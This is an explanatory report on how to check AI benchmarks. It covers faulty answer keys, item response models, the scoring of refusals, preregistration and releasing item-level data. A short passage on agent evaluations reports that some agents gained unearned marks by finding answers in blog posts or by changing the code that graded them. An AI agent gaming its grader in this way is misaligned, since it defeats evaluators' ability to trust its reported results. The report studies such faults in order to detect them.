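*AI Cartography* compares six possible structures for a leaderboard of more than 4,000 models. The structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted hidden answers best, with an average error of 0.21. Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, did almost as well, with an average error of 0.22. In every structure, some questions still varied together in ways the factors did not explain.

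### Sound questions about wolves

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* analyzes OpenEval data, including data from a test that seems to measure something besides the ability in its name. The test is Task 15 of bAbI, called basic deduction. In a typical question, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must answer what Emily is afraid of.

The researchers used factor analysis to sort the questions into three groups, so that models tended to succeed or fail on the questions in a group together. The groups closely matched the correct answers:

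| Correct answer | Questions in group 1 | Questions in group 2 | Questions in group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 221 | 3 | 0 |
| Wolf | 6 | 326 | 0 |
| Sheep | 0 | 0 | 240 |

If the questions measured only deduction, which animal is the right answer shouldn't affect a model's score. Some models seem to prefer particular animals, perhaps because people usually describe wolves as frightening. A model that always answered "wolf" would get about a third of the questions right without any deduction. Checking the answer keys would not reveal this problem, because the keys can all be correct.

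The result for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was more favourable. The researchers kept four factors and had GPT-5 suggest a name for each after reading the 100 questions with the strongest loadings. The factors seemed to reflect kinds of thinking, such as quantitative modelling or simple recall, more than school subjects. This fits the purpose of MMLU-Pro, which was designed to require more reasoning than MMLU.

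The researchers then compared scores on each set of 100 questions with scores on two other benchmarks, GPQA (science) and Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics). As they expected, quantitative modelling scores correlated with both, and recall scores correlated more weakly with both. This is a small example of convergent and discriminant evidence, which the researchers describe as tentative. The names "quantitative modelling" and "recall" also partly reflect how GPT-5 interpreted the questions.

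### What do benchmark makers report?

Many benchmark makers give little evidence about what their scores measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024.

| What the makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark should measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities | 35.2% |
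| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

In the review, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, often because people disagree about terms such as "harmlessness". The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes makers who only suggested that their design reflected what users want. The percentages are also approximate, since two experts who reviewed the same 46 papers had an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review may miss benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

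Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the ability and measure its parts separately.
- Control for other demands, such as a difficult answer format.
- Choose questions that represent the full range of relevant tasks.
- Explain the limits of any reused questions.
- Check for leaks and keep some questions private.
- Report the sample size and the uncertainty in the scores.
- Study the models' errors to see whether they come from the intended ability.
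- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures that ability.

The second recommendation would help with the maths test. The tester could first ask simple questions about each story to find out whether a model had failed at reading or at maths. The fourth recommendation matters when benchmark makers borrow human exams. AIME, an American maths competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use convenient numbers, and success on them may not carry over to harder arithmetic.

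### Equal scores, different answers

Two models with the same accuracy may not be interchangeable. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers to 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro. Models with similar accuracy answered 16% to 66% of the questions differently. Among models with accuracy above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%.

These figures need a baseline. Suppose two models each get 70% of ten-option questions right and their errors are unrelated. They would both be right on 49% of the questions and make the same mistake on about 1%, so they would disagree on about 50%. The best models disagree less than that, which means they share many strengths and weaknesses. Another useful baseline would be how often a single model changes its answers when someone rewords the questions.

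The disagreements matter most when researchers use a model to label data. Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug had a true effect of 1.0 on reports of side effects. They also simulated three annotators who made different mistakes.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly misses side effects in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
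| Mostly misses side effects in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The last two annotators have almost the same accuracy, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. Both estimates are further from the truth than the least accurate annotator's.

Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies, with eight language models replacing the human annotators. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American pupils, whose essays had been scored by hand. The original study estimated the programme's effect on social studies writing at 0.44 standard deviations. With the models' scores, the estimate ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. GPT-oss-120B agreed best with the human scores, but its estimate was not the closest to the original.

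The second study examined whether Russian state television linked officials to good economic news more often than to bad news. The original study found that it did. Two of the eight models gave the opposite result, and one of those two disagreed with GPT-oss-120B on half of the news items.

These two studies show that the choice of model can change a scientific conclusion. They are weaker evidence about models with equal scores, because the eight models vary greatly in size and probably in accuracy. The human labels could also be wrong, especially for news items where the attribution was only implied. The simulation is clearer evidence for the narrower point about equal accuracy.

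### Is it enough for a benchmark to rank or predict?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that model rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because these rankings often carry over to other datasets, as they did from ImageNet to ImageNot. On this view, a benchmark can be useful even if nobody knows exactly which ability it measures.

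History offers some support. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how a neural network's win on ImageNet in 2012 started the deep learning boom. Researchers only needed to see that the new method was better than the old ones. They still rely on this kind of comparison. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a new method is justified largely by beating the best previous score.

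For the maths test with long stories, how well this argument works depends on how strongly maths and reading ability are correlated. If they are unrelated and both follow a bell curve, a very long test puts two randomly chosen models in the right order for maths about 75% of the time. If they correlate at 0.64, the average in Kearns's data, this rises to about 86%. Rankings can therefore be fairly good even when a test mixes abilities, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. But close competitors may still end up in the wrong order, particularly if one developer has concentrated on reading.

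Hardt's view applies to decisions that depend only on which model or method is better overall, such as which of two training methods to develop further. A similar argument applies to prediction. If past scores on the maths test had predicted how well models processed insurance claims, an insurer could use the test to choose a model for that job without knowing how much of the score came from reading.

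Neither argument supports a claim about a particular ability. Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score can rank models by overall safety, but two models with the same total can differ greatly in one kind of behaviour. A regulator who wants to know whether a model will help with a cyberattack needs evidence about that behaviour. A ranking also doesn't show whether one model can replace another as an annotator, because the effect of a model's errors depends on which items it gets wrong.

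Predictions can also fail as models change. Suppose an accounting firm finds that the maths test predicts how well current models do pure calculation, because the best readers are also the best at maths. If developers then train new models on long documents, those models will read better and score higher on the test even if their maths does not improve. The firm would overestimate the new models' ability to calculate until it compared their scores with their actual calculations.

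## How well do automatic checks find faulty items?

Automatic checks work well for choosing which items experts should review first, but they miss many faults. In a test on MMLU, at least 63 of the 69 answer keys flagged by the simplest check were wrong, but the check missed 60% of the wrong keys that experts had already found. Most of these checks use only the record of which models passed which items, so running them on old results takes almost no resources.

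### Strong models that fail where weak models pass

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of models that fail it, but this can't separate faulty items from sound ones, because models also fail sound items that are hard. Looking at which models fail helps more. In this made-up example, six models answer two true-or-false items.

| Model | Score on the other items | Item 1 | Item 2 |
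|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| C | 70% | 0 | 1 |
| D | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| E | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| F | 40% | 0 | 1 |

Three models fail each item, so the items are equally difficult. But passing item 1 correlates at 0.68 with the score on the other items, while passing item 2 correlates at −0.68.

A wrong key would explain the scores on item 2, because it would mark down the models most likely to answer correctly and give credit to those that answer incorrectly. With the right key, the column for item 2 would be identical to the column for item 1.

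The same reversal appears in the two-parameter item response model, where an AI model with ability θ passes an item with difficulty b and discrimination a with probability P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)). If a true-or-false item has the wrong answer key, the AI model passes by answering incorrectly, which has probability 1 − σ(a(θ − b)) = σ(−a(θ − b)), so the wrong key changes a to −a. For example, if a is 2 and b is 1 under the right key, then under the wrong key an AI model with ability 0 passes 88% of the time and one with ability 2 passes 12% of the time.

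The reversal is weaker with four options. A weak model that guesses will match a wrong key about a quarter of the time, while a strong model almost never will.

Sound items can also have a negative correlation. Strong models may all choose a plausible wrong option while weak models guess and are sometimes right. Weak models may have memorised the answer, or the item may need an ability that the rest of the test doesn't. With few models, a negative correlation can also occur by chance. If the three models that passed item 2 had been picked at random from the six, the correlation would be −0.68 or lower one time in ten, so 1,000 such items would produce about 100 false alarms.

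### Experts review the 50 most suspicious items

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, tried this approach on nine benchmarks. They assume, as testers do when they report only a total score, that the total captures everything the test can reveal about a model's ability. They prove that no two items can then be negatively correlated, so an item that is negatively correlated with another deserves a second look.

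They used three statistics to find such items:

- The item's correlation with the total score.
- Its average tetrachoric correlation with the other items. This estimates how strongly two pass-or-fail results would correlate if we could see the continuous abilities behind them.
- Its scalability, which compares how much the item varies together with the others against what chance would produce.

Truong and colleagues first ran the three statistics on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, because reviewers had already marked 88 of its 997 questions as faulty. All three found these faults faster than simpler measures of how much the models disagreed. None found every fault, and each flagged a partly different set of questions.

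They then used the tetrachoric correlation to flag 50 items from each of the nine benchmarks, based on the results of 40 to 91 models. Two doctors reviewed the medical questions, a native speaker reviewed a set of Thai exams, and one of the makers of the safety test AIR-Bench reviewed its items. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 flagged items (84%).

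That figure is the highest of nine, so the figure for a new benchmark will probably be lower. It also needs a baseline, because the experts reviewed only flagged items, and a random 50 would contain some faults too. On GSM8K, Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 questions and found about 30 faulty, about 28 of them because of grading. For example, the grader rejected "$7.00" because the key was "$7", although the question gave prices in dollars and cents. A GSM8K question picked at random would therefore have been faulty about 30% of the time.

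Some of the faults would be hard to find by reading the answer key. In one Thai question, the right answer was seven, but the option that should have been seven was three, probably because scanning software had confused two similar Thai numerals. An AIR-Bench item asks for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better marks, because their stories contained no harmful stereotype.

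Negative correlations can also come from combining sound items that reward different things. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that models scoring well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tend to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones. A tester who merged the two into one safety test could flag many good items as faulty. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that a test measures a single ability.

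### A curve with a ceiling

The two-parameter formula assumes that a sufficiently strong model will always pass an item with positive discrimination. Land and Bikel used a version with two more parameters:

P(pass) = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

The floor c is the chance that a very weak model passes, for example by guessing, and the ceiling d is the chance that a very strong model does. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, which makes the chance of passing fall towards zero as ability rises. The method flags the item if the second version fits the results better.

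The method flagged 874 items when applied to 114 models and about 19,000 items from seven benchmarks. To check the flags, GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each answer key. It judged that 81% of the flagged items had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Because there were so many unflagged items, these rates imply that the method found only a little over half of the faulty items.

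Flags were more reliable for the 200 most suspicious items. Excluding items with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong answer key. Counting how many of the ten strongest models missed each item did almost as well, at 91.5%, but looking for low discrimination in the ordinary two-parameter model reached only 72.5%. The main clue is therefore that the strongest models choose a different answer from the key, which a tester can check without fitting any curve.

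These percentages depend on the judgement of GPT-5.4, which may share blind spots with the models it was checking. They also depend on what counts as a wrong key. Each hard chat item in the RM-Bench benchmark pairs a short correct answer with a long, detailed one that contains a deliberate factual error. The method flagged 32% of these items. In one flagged item, the short answer to a request for a recipe is a single sentence describing the dish. Land and Bikel count this as a wrong key because the detailed answer is more useful. The benchmark's makers could reasonably disagree, because they wanted to test whether models prefer style to accuracy.

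The method also flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, which contains only questions that two independent experts had answered correctly. Land and Bikel treated the answer keys for these six as correct and the flags as false alarms. Weak models had guessed on them, while strong models had agreed on a plausible wrong answer. A wrong key would produce the same pattern, so only someone who knows the subject can tell whether the key is wrong.

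If every model fails an item, strong and weak models score the same on it, so the curve has no difference to fit. Land and Bikel set aside 27 such items and reviewed them by hand. They concluded that 22 had a wrong answer key and that the other five had no clear best answer.

### When every model disagrees with the key

Unanimous disagreement with the answer key can by itself help identify faulty questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a test of this by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key.

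The researchers could settle 63 of the 69 cases, and the answer key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of these. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other. Even if all six unsettled keys are right, 91% of the flags were correct.

One of these questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the standard textbook answer, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

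The signal missed most of the errors that people had found. The models unanimously opposed only 34 of the 85 keys that the expert review by Gema and colleagues had already corrected. But they also exposed 29 wrong keys that the experts had missed, for a total of 63.

We can use the overlap between the two searches to estimate how many wrong keys remain. The signal found 34 of the 85 wrong keys that experts found, or 40%. If the 63 it found in all are also 40% of all wrong keys, the total is about 158. The two searches together found 114, which leaves about 44. The real number is probably higher, because errors that are obvious to experts are likely to be obvious to models too, which would make the 40% too high.

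The detection rate is low partly because the check requires all the models to agree. If each of 12 models independently gave the right answer to 93% of the questions with wrong keys, all 12 would be right on only 42% of them (0.93¹²). A single model that has memorised the false key would also break the agreement.

A tester could require less agreement, but this would produce more false alarms. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on medical questions and had Claude Opus 5.5 review 612 of the answer keys without seeing the models' answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, checked each of the 136 objections and upheld 125.

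| Questions | Reviewed | Faulty, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 models failed, and at least eight gave the same answer | 94 | 59 (63%) |
| The four leading models disagreed with one another | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| The rest, mostly questions that all 12 models passed | 73 | 6 (8%) |

When the models agreed on an answer other than the key, the question was much more likely to be faulty, but reviewers still upheld the key in 37% of these cases. Questions that divided the leading models had different faults. Of the 60 that reviewers rejected, 39 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed and only four had a plainly wrong key. Checking only for agreement against the key will therefore miss many ambiguous questions. Removing all 125 faulty questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except that two tied models separated.

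### Why agreement is weak proof

Models can agree against a key because the key is wrong or because they all make the same mistake. Let p be the share of items with wrong keys. Let u be the chance that all the models agree against a wrong key, and v the chance that they agree against a correct one. Then:

share of flags that are right = pu / (pu + (1 − p)v)

Suppose 3% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and a check flags items where the models agree on an answer that differs from the key. If the check flags 40% of the wrong keys and one in 1,000 of the correct ones, 93% of the flagged keys are wrong. If it instead flags one in 20 of the correct keys, that share falls to 20%. The same check can therefore work very well on one benchmark and badly on another.

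Models tend to make the same mistakes, which raises v. If their mistakes were independent, v would be tiny. Three models that each fail 10% of four-option questions, and choose among the wrong options at random, would all pick the same wrong option about once in 9,000 questions.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. The researchers used InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and GPT-5 nano. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the answers between questions, the figure fell to 26% or 27%.

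On 134 questions (8.9%), every model whose answer the software could read chose the same option, and that option differed from the answer key. A bug in an earlier version of the audit software had hidden all but 12 of these. Nobody has checked the 134 keys, so the researchers call the questions candidates for review. These candidates were most common among questions about what an image shows (up to 14.4%) and least common in maths and reasoning (4.4% to 6.8%). Some of the image keys may be wrong, but small models could also all misread an image in the same way.

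The check is even weaker on yes-or-no questions. There is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

Models share mistakes partly because they learn from the same texts. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes 59 questions whose answers changed when a published text, such as an EU regulation, was officially corrected. Five models answered without access to the documents. They often gave neither version, but of the 127 answers that did give one, 57 (45%) gave the uncorrected version. On three questions, all five models repeated the original error. For example, they described a safety test for plastic food packaging as optional, although the corrected text makes it mandatory. If a benchmark used the corrected texts, this check would flag the correct keys for those three questions.

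### Medical questions

Unanimous mistakes seem especially common on medical questions. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a model answer each question eight times. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong according to the answer key. On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

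These are repeated answers from a single model, so they agree more than answers from 12 different models would. The study used small models with about 8 billion parameters, which did little better than guessing on the expert-level questions. The figures show that consistency proves little, but they don't measure how often leading models from different companies would all be wrong.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can give the same wrong answer every time because it learned a false belief in training. They tested this by searching for evidence against each answer the model gave every time, then asking the model again. It abandoned wrong answers 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and correct ones 3.3% to 5.5% of the time. The difference is useful, but the model still kept most of its wrong answers.

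Unclear questions probably contribute. The doctors who reviewed MedQA for Truong and colleagues found questions that left out necessary details or referred to missing images, and options so similar that experts could argue for more than one. Models may all make the same reasonable assumption about such a question and still give an answer that doesn't match the key. Some of the 100 "wrong" answers may also be right, since Wang and colleagues used the published keys. On medical questions, the models could share a mistake or the key could be wrong, so a doctor has to review the disputed ones.

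### Can we trust item response models on AI data?

Item response models are reliable enough to suggest items for review when a tester has results from many varied AI models. Their estimates for single items can be badly wrong when the AI models are few or closely related.

*Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) names three assumptions behind the two-parameter model:

- A higher ability never lowers the chance of passing an item.
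- A single ability explains the results.
- Once we know a model's ability, its result on one item gives no further information about its result on another.

The method can detect a wrong answer key because it breaks the first assumption. But a test that measures two abilities breaks the second assumption, and questions that share a passage break the third. Either problem can make a sound item look faulty.

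The models are also far from a random sample, because many are related to one another. Land and Bikel left out models with nearly identical results, but correlations between the remaining models still reached 0.78. An item's difficulty and discrimination can depend on which models are tested. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have to check that a scale holds across different groups of respondents.

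Jiang and colleagues tested the standard software on 18,000 simulations based on six real benchmarks, where they knew the true values. They compared four ways of fitting the statistical models. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size but gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or when the AI models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Real results may be even harder to analyze, because they need not follow the formula that generated the simulated ones.

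Land and Bikel measured how fault detection changes as the number of models falls. The table shows how many of the 100 most suspicious items had a wrong key, again excluding items with no single best answer.

| Models used | Ceiling method | Counting failures among the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With 15 models or fewer, the simple count does at least as well as the statistical model. Truong and colleagues also found that their results improved with more models from more developers, and they recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, far more than a company has when it tests five versions of its own model.

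The choice of models can matter as much as the number of models. Hu, Liang and colleagues (*Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026) ranked six models by overall score and had each answer every question 20 times. They flagged questions on which weaker models did better than stronger ones by more than chance would explain. On the same GSM8K questions, they flagged 4% with one family of Qwen models and 28% with a mixture of models from different developers, so most of that difference must come from the models.

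On GPQA, the method flagged between 48% and 58% of the questions, depending on the models. This is probably because the questions were too hard for the models, most of which were small. Experts wrote and checked the benchmark, so it's unlikely that half of its answer keys are wrong. On a four-option question, a model that guesses is right about a quarter of the time, while a slightly better model that always picks the same tempting wrong option is never right. The weaker model then does score higher, even though the key is correct.

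False alarms like these take up some of a reviewer's time, but they do more harm if a tester deletes flagged items automatically. Most of these methods flag items that strong models fail, so deleting them all would also remove sound questions that the leading models can't answer. Those models' scores would then rise even though the models hadn't improved.

### What each check catches, misses and wrongly flags

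| Check | Catches | Misses | Wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative correlation with other items | Wrong keys, misleading wording and grading faults that cost strong models marks | Faults that affect all models alike | Sound items that need a different ability |
| Item response model with a ceiling | Wrong keys that strong models reject | Items that every model fails, and nearly half of all faults in one large test | Hard questions with a tempting wrong option |
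| Reversals in a ranked set of models | Items on which better models do worse | Faults that don't change the order of the models | Many questions that are too hard for the models used |
| Unanimous disagreement with the key | Clear errors, including on items that every model fails | 60% of known wrong keys on MMLU, and many ambiguous questions | Items on which the models share a mistake |
| An AI reviewer that reads the question and key | Ambiguous, outdated and wrong keys, even with no other models' results | Mistakes that the reviewer also believes | Correct keys that contradict the reviewer's false beliefs |

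The AI reviewer is the only one of these checks that examines the question's content. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of the faults it reported were real. But grade-school maths is easy for such a model, and o1 also saw examples of the answers that the grader had rejected. It would probably do worse on questions it can't answer.

A wrong answer key is much harder to detect when the models agree with it. If a benchmark used the uncorrected version of the food-packaging rule, all five models would pass the question and none of the checks based on their results would flag it. These checks would also miss a leaked answer that every model has memorised, or a coding test that accepts incomplete work, as some in SWE-Bench Pro do. They are therefore much better at finding faults that lower strong models' scores than faults that raise every model's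 score. A tester who repairs only the flagged items will tend to raise scores, even if the benchmark contained just as many faults that inflate them.

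## Which checks should come before a score is used as evidence?

A tester should first check for missing answers, then the grading, then the questions and their answer keys, then any self-reports, and finally whether the test measures what it is named for. Each later check relies on records that the earlier checks have cleaned.

| Step | What the tester does | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
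| 1. Non-answers and defaults | Counts refusals, crashed runs, unreadable replies and values that the software filled in | Every later step assumes that a record holds something the model answered |
| 2. Grading | Compares a random sample of grades with human judgements | A missing answer shows nothing about whether the grader works |
| 3. Items and keys | Flags suspicious items and asks experts to review them | The flags depend on which models passed, so grading errors cause false alarms |
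| 4. Self-reports | Checks whether confidence varies with correctness, and questionnaire answers with content | The confidence check needs to know which answers are right |
| 5. Construct | Compares scores with other tests and with results outside the test | Errors in the scores distort these comparisons |
| 6. Total | Reports the score, its uncertainty and every exclusion and correction | The interval should describe the score that people will use |

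The order of the checks can change the final score only because real checks fail on bad records. Grading caused about 28 of the roughly 30 faults that Truong and colleagues found in the first 100 GSM8K questions, so a tester who started with the answer keys would have paid experts to review keys that were mostly right. The early steps also cost the least.

The order applies only to checking results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. Testers may also have to go back a step, because a repair can introduce a new fault, as it did for Li and colleagues.

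### A worked example

A made-up model answers 200 questions, and the software marks 150 of them correct.

| Step | Correct | Counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first recorded | 150 | 200 | 75.0% |
| Remove 10 failed runs, all marked wrong | 150 | 190 | 78.9% |
| Restore 6 right answers that the grader rejected | 156 | 190 | 82.1% |
| Correct 12 wrong answer keys | 164 | 190 | 86.3% |

Ten of the wrong keys had hidden a right answer and two had rewarded a wrong one, so correcting them adds eight marks.

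If the model also stated its confidence, the tester should correct the answer keys before screening those statements, because ten of the 34 answers still marked wrong before the correction are right.

The 95% interval around the corrected score runs from 80.7% to 90.5%. The interval around the original score of 75.0% runs from 68.6% to 80.5%, which excludes the corrected score. These intervals account only for chance in which questions are on the test, not for crashed runs or wrong answer keys.

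A tester who removes the failed runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those ten questions as on the others. It might not have, for example if the runs crashed because hard questions made the model think for too long. The best solution is to run the ten questions again. If that's impossible, the tester can give a range for the final score, from 82.0% if all ten answers were wrong to 87.0% if all ten were right.

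### Why reviewers should also check answers marked correct

If the experts had reviewed only the 34 answers still marked wrong, they would have found the ten that were correct but missed the two answers elsewhere that didn't deserve credit. The score would have been 166 out of 190, or 87.4%. Reviewing only the answers marked wrong can only raise a score. Here the result is 1.1 points higher than a review of all the answers would give, and the difference would be larger on a test with many leaked answers or weak grading.

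OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was one-sided because it covered only tasks that a model often failed. It still found more faulty tasks than the 5% to 10% Epoch AI had estimated earlier. In its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI aimed to check both whether failures reflect real limitations and whether passes reflect complete solutions.

Faults in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can make scores too low or too high. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several testing organisations. Grading faults understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 16% on one benchmark and Claude Opus 4.5's by 17% on another. Other agents gained unearned marks by finding the answers in blog posts or changing the code that graded them.

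Checking passes takes more work than checking failures because there are usually more passes. If seven of the 156 passes in the example were undeserved, the score would be 3.7 points too high, and a tester who reviewed a random 50 passes would miss all seven about 6% of the time. A targeted search can help. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest looking at agents that succeeded in suspiciously few steps or solved hard tasks while failing easy ones.

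A repair can also favour one model over another. If a developer corrects only the questions its own model failed, faulty questions that only rival models failed still lower those models' scores. Every model in a comparison needs a new score on the same repaired questions.

### Does a refusal count as an error?

How to score a refusal depends on what the score is for. A score for usefulness should count refusals as failures, because they don't help the customer. A test of whether a model could help build a weapon should treat them as missing data, because someone might find a way around the refusal. If the test measures whether a model turns down harmful requests, a refusal can be the right answer.

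Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored very differently depending on how testers handled blocked questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, safety filters blocked many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Testers could count a blocked question as a failure or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI, a company that tests models, published both results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 ranked second with a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 helped, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

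Neither figure measures how much science Fable 5 knows. The 37.6-point gap comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Fable 5 therefore refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions and was right on at least 89% of those it answered. Its accuracy on the refused questions might have been different, because the filters targeted particular subjects.

A tester can avoid much of the confusion by reporting the number of refusals and the score under each scoring rule. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to do this for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. An older model replaced the tested model on 23 of 267 tasks and completed 16 of them.

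| Treatment of the 23 tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Accept the older model's work | 85.0% |
| Count them as failures | 79.0% |
| Leave them out | 86.5% |

The harness also affects how often a model refuses. On one biology benchmark, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of tasks with one harness and 16.8% with another. Testers should therefore name both the model and the harness when they report a refusal rate.

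Refusals can be hard to find. Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on a set of cybersecurity challenges and found that some agents had declined key steps or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many of these cases. The researchers then had a language model sort each attempt into one of four groups, from no refusal to complete refusal. They advise testers to also check a sample of the attempts in which the software found no refusal, since otherwise testers can't know how many refusals it missed.

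A tester who measures stated confidence should leave refusals out and report their number, as Cacioli does.

### Should testers repair faulty items or delete them?

If experts have confirmed the faults, deleting the faulty items often gives nearly the same score as repairing them. In the example, deleting all 12 items with wrong answer keys leaves 154 correct answers out of 178, or 86.5%, compared with 86.3% after repair.

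Deletion does more harm when a tester trusts an automatic check and skips the review. Suppose software flags 20 of the 34 answers still marked wrong, but only ten of those items have wrong keys. The other ten are sound questions that the model got wrong. Deleting all 20 would leave 156 correct answers out of 170, or 91.8%. The test would also lose some of the hard questions that help tell strong models apart.

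Repair keeps those questions, but it takes longer, and the new version can be easier than the original or contain a new mistake. Having two teams write corrections independently, as Zhai and colleagues did, reduces this risk. If experts can't settle many of the items, the tester should report the score with and without them.

Repairing or deleting items creates a new test. Testers should give it a new version number so that nobody mistakes a score gain from repairs for progress in AI.

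### Fixing the rules before anyone sees the scores

The same 200 records give a score from 75.0% to 91.8%, depending on the choices described above. A developer who sees the results before choosing a rule could pick the most flattering one without making up any numbers, and might sincerely believe it was correct.

The Network recommends preregistration, which means settling the aims and methods before collecting data. A tester can decide in advance what counts as a non-answer, how to choose items for review, who will review them and when to remove a faulty item, even without knowing which answer keys are wrong. The reviewers should not know which model gave an answer or whether the software marked it correct.

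When a rule turns out to be bad, the tester should change it and report the results under both versions. Cacioli changed the confidence screen in this way and presents its verdicts only as descriptions of the models tested.

Li and colleagues propose keeping a public log of every fault. Each entry records how the testers found the fault, which results it affected, whether an earlier fix caused it, and how much fixing it changed the main result. Readers can then tell a clean result from one that nobody examined.

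They also propose six checks that an audit has to pass before anyone treats its results as confirmed. For instance, software that searches replies for an answer must find one in at least 95% of them. None of their own ten results could have qualified, because the researchers had not yet fully put two of the checks into practice. The study therefore doesn't show whether the checks can separate good results from bad ones.

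Testers who tune their prompts to get the best performance from a model should not report a score on the same questions they used for tuning. As a rough guide, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the other 20% to 30% for the final score. On a test of 200 items, that leaves 40 to 60 for the final score. With 50 items, a score of 86.3% would be uncertain by nearly 10 points in either direction, so small benchmarks may not have enough items for much tuning.

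### Should testers publish the item-level data?

Outsiders can repeat few of these checks if they have only the total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that testers publish item-level data with every score, where legal and ethical. Each record would contain the question, the prompt the model received, the model's settings, its response and the grade.

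OpenEval is meant to show that this is practical. It stores 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items from many benchmarks in one format, and it comes with software to check new contributions. Such an archive could help small teams, because many methods for finding faulty items need results from dozens of models. But OpenEval has results from 252 models for some datasets and from only 11 for others, which is too few for some of these methods.

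Publishing questions may make it easier for models to memorise them, but the researchers argue that secrecy also makes leaks harder to prevent, since developers can't remove questions from their training data without knowing what the questions are. They suggest keeping some items private, giving access only to registered researchers, or waiting for a fixed period before release, but acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work.

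Their reply is convincing for benchmarks such as MMLU, whose questions are already online. It is weaker for a private test such as FrontierMath, where a leak could make the whole test useless. The owner could still publish which models passed each numbered question, without releasing the question text. Outsiders could then point out questions that strong models fail and weak models pass, and the owner could review them.

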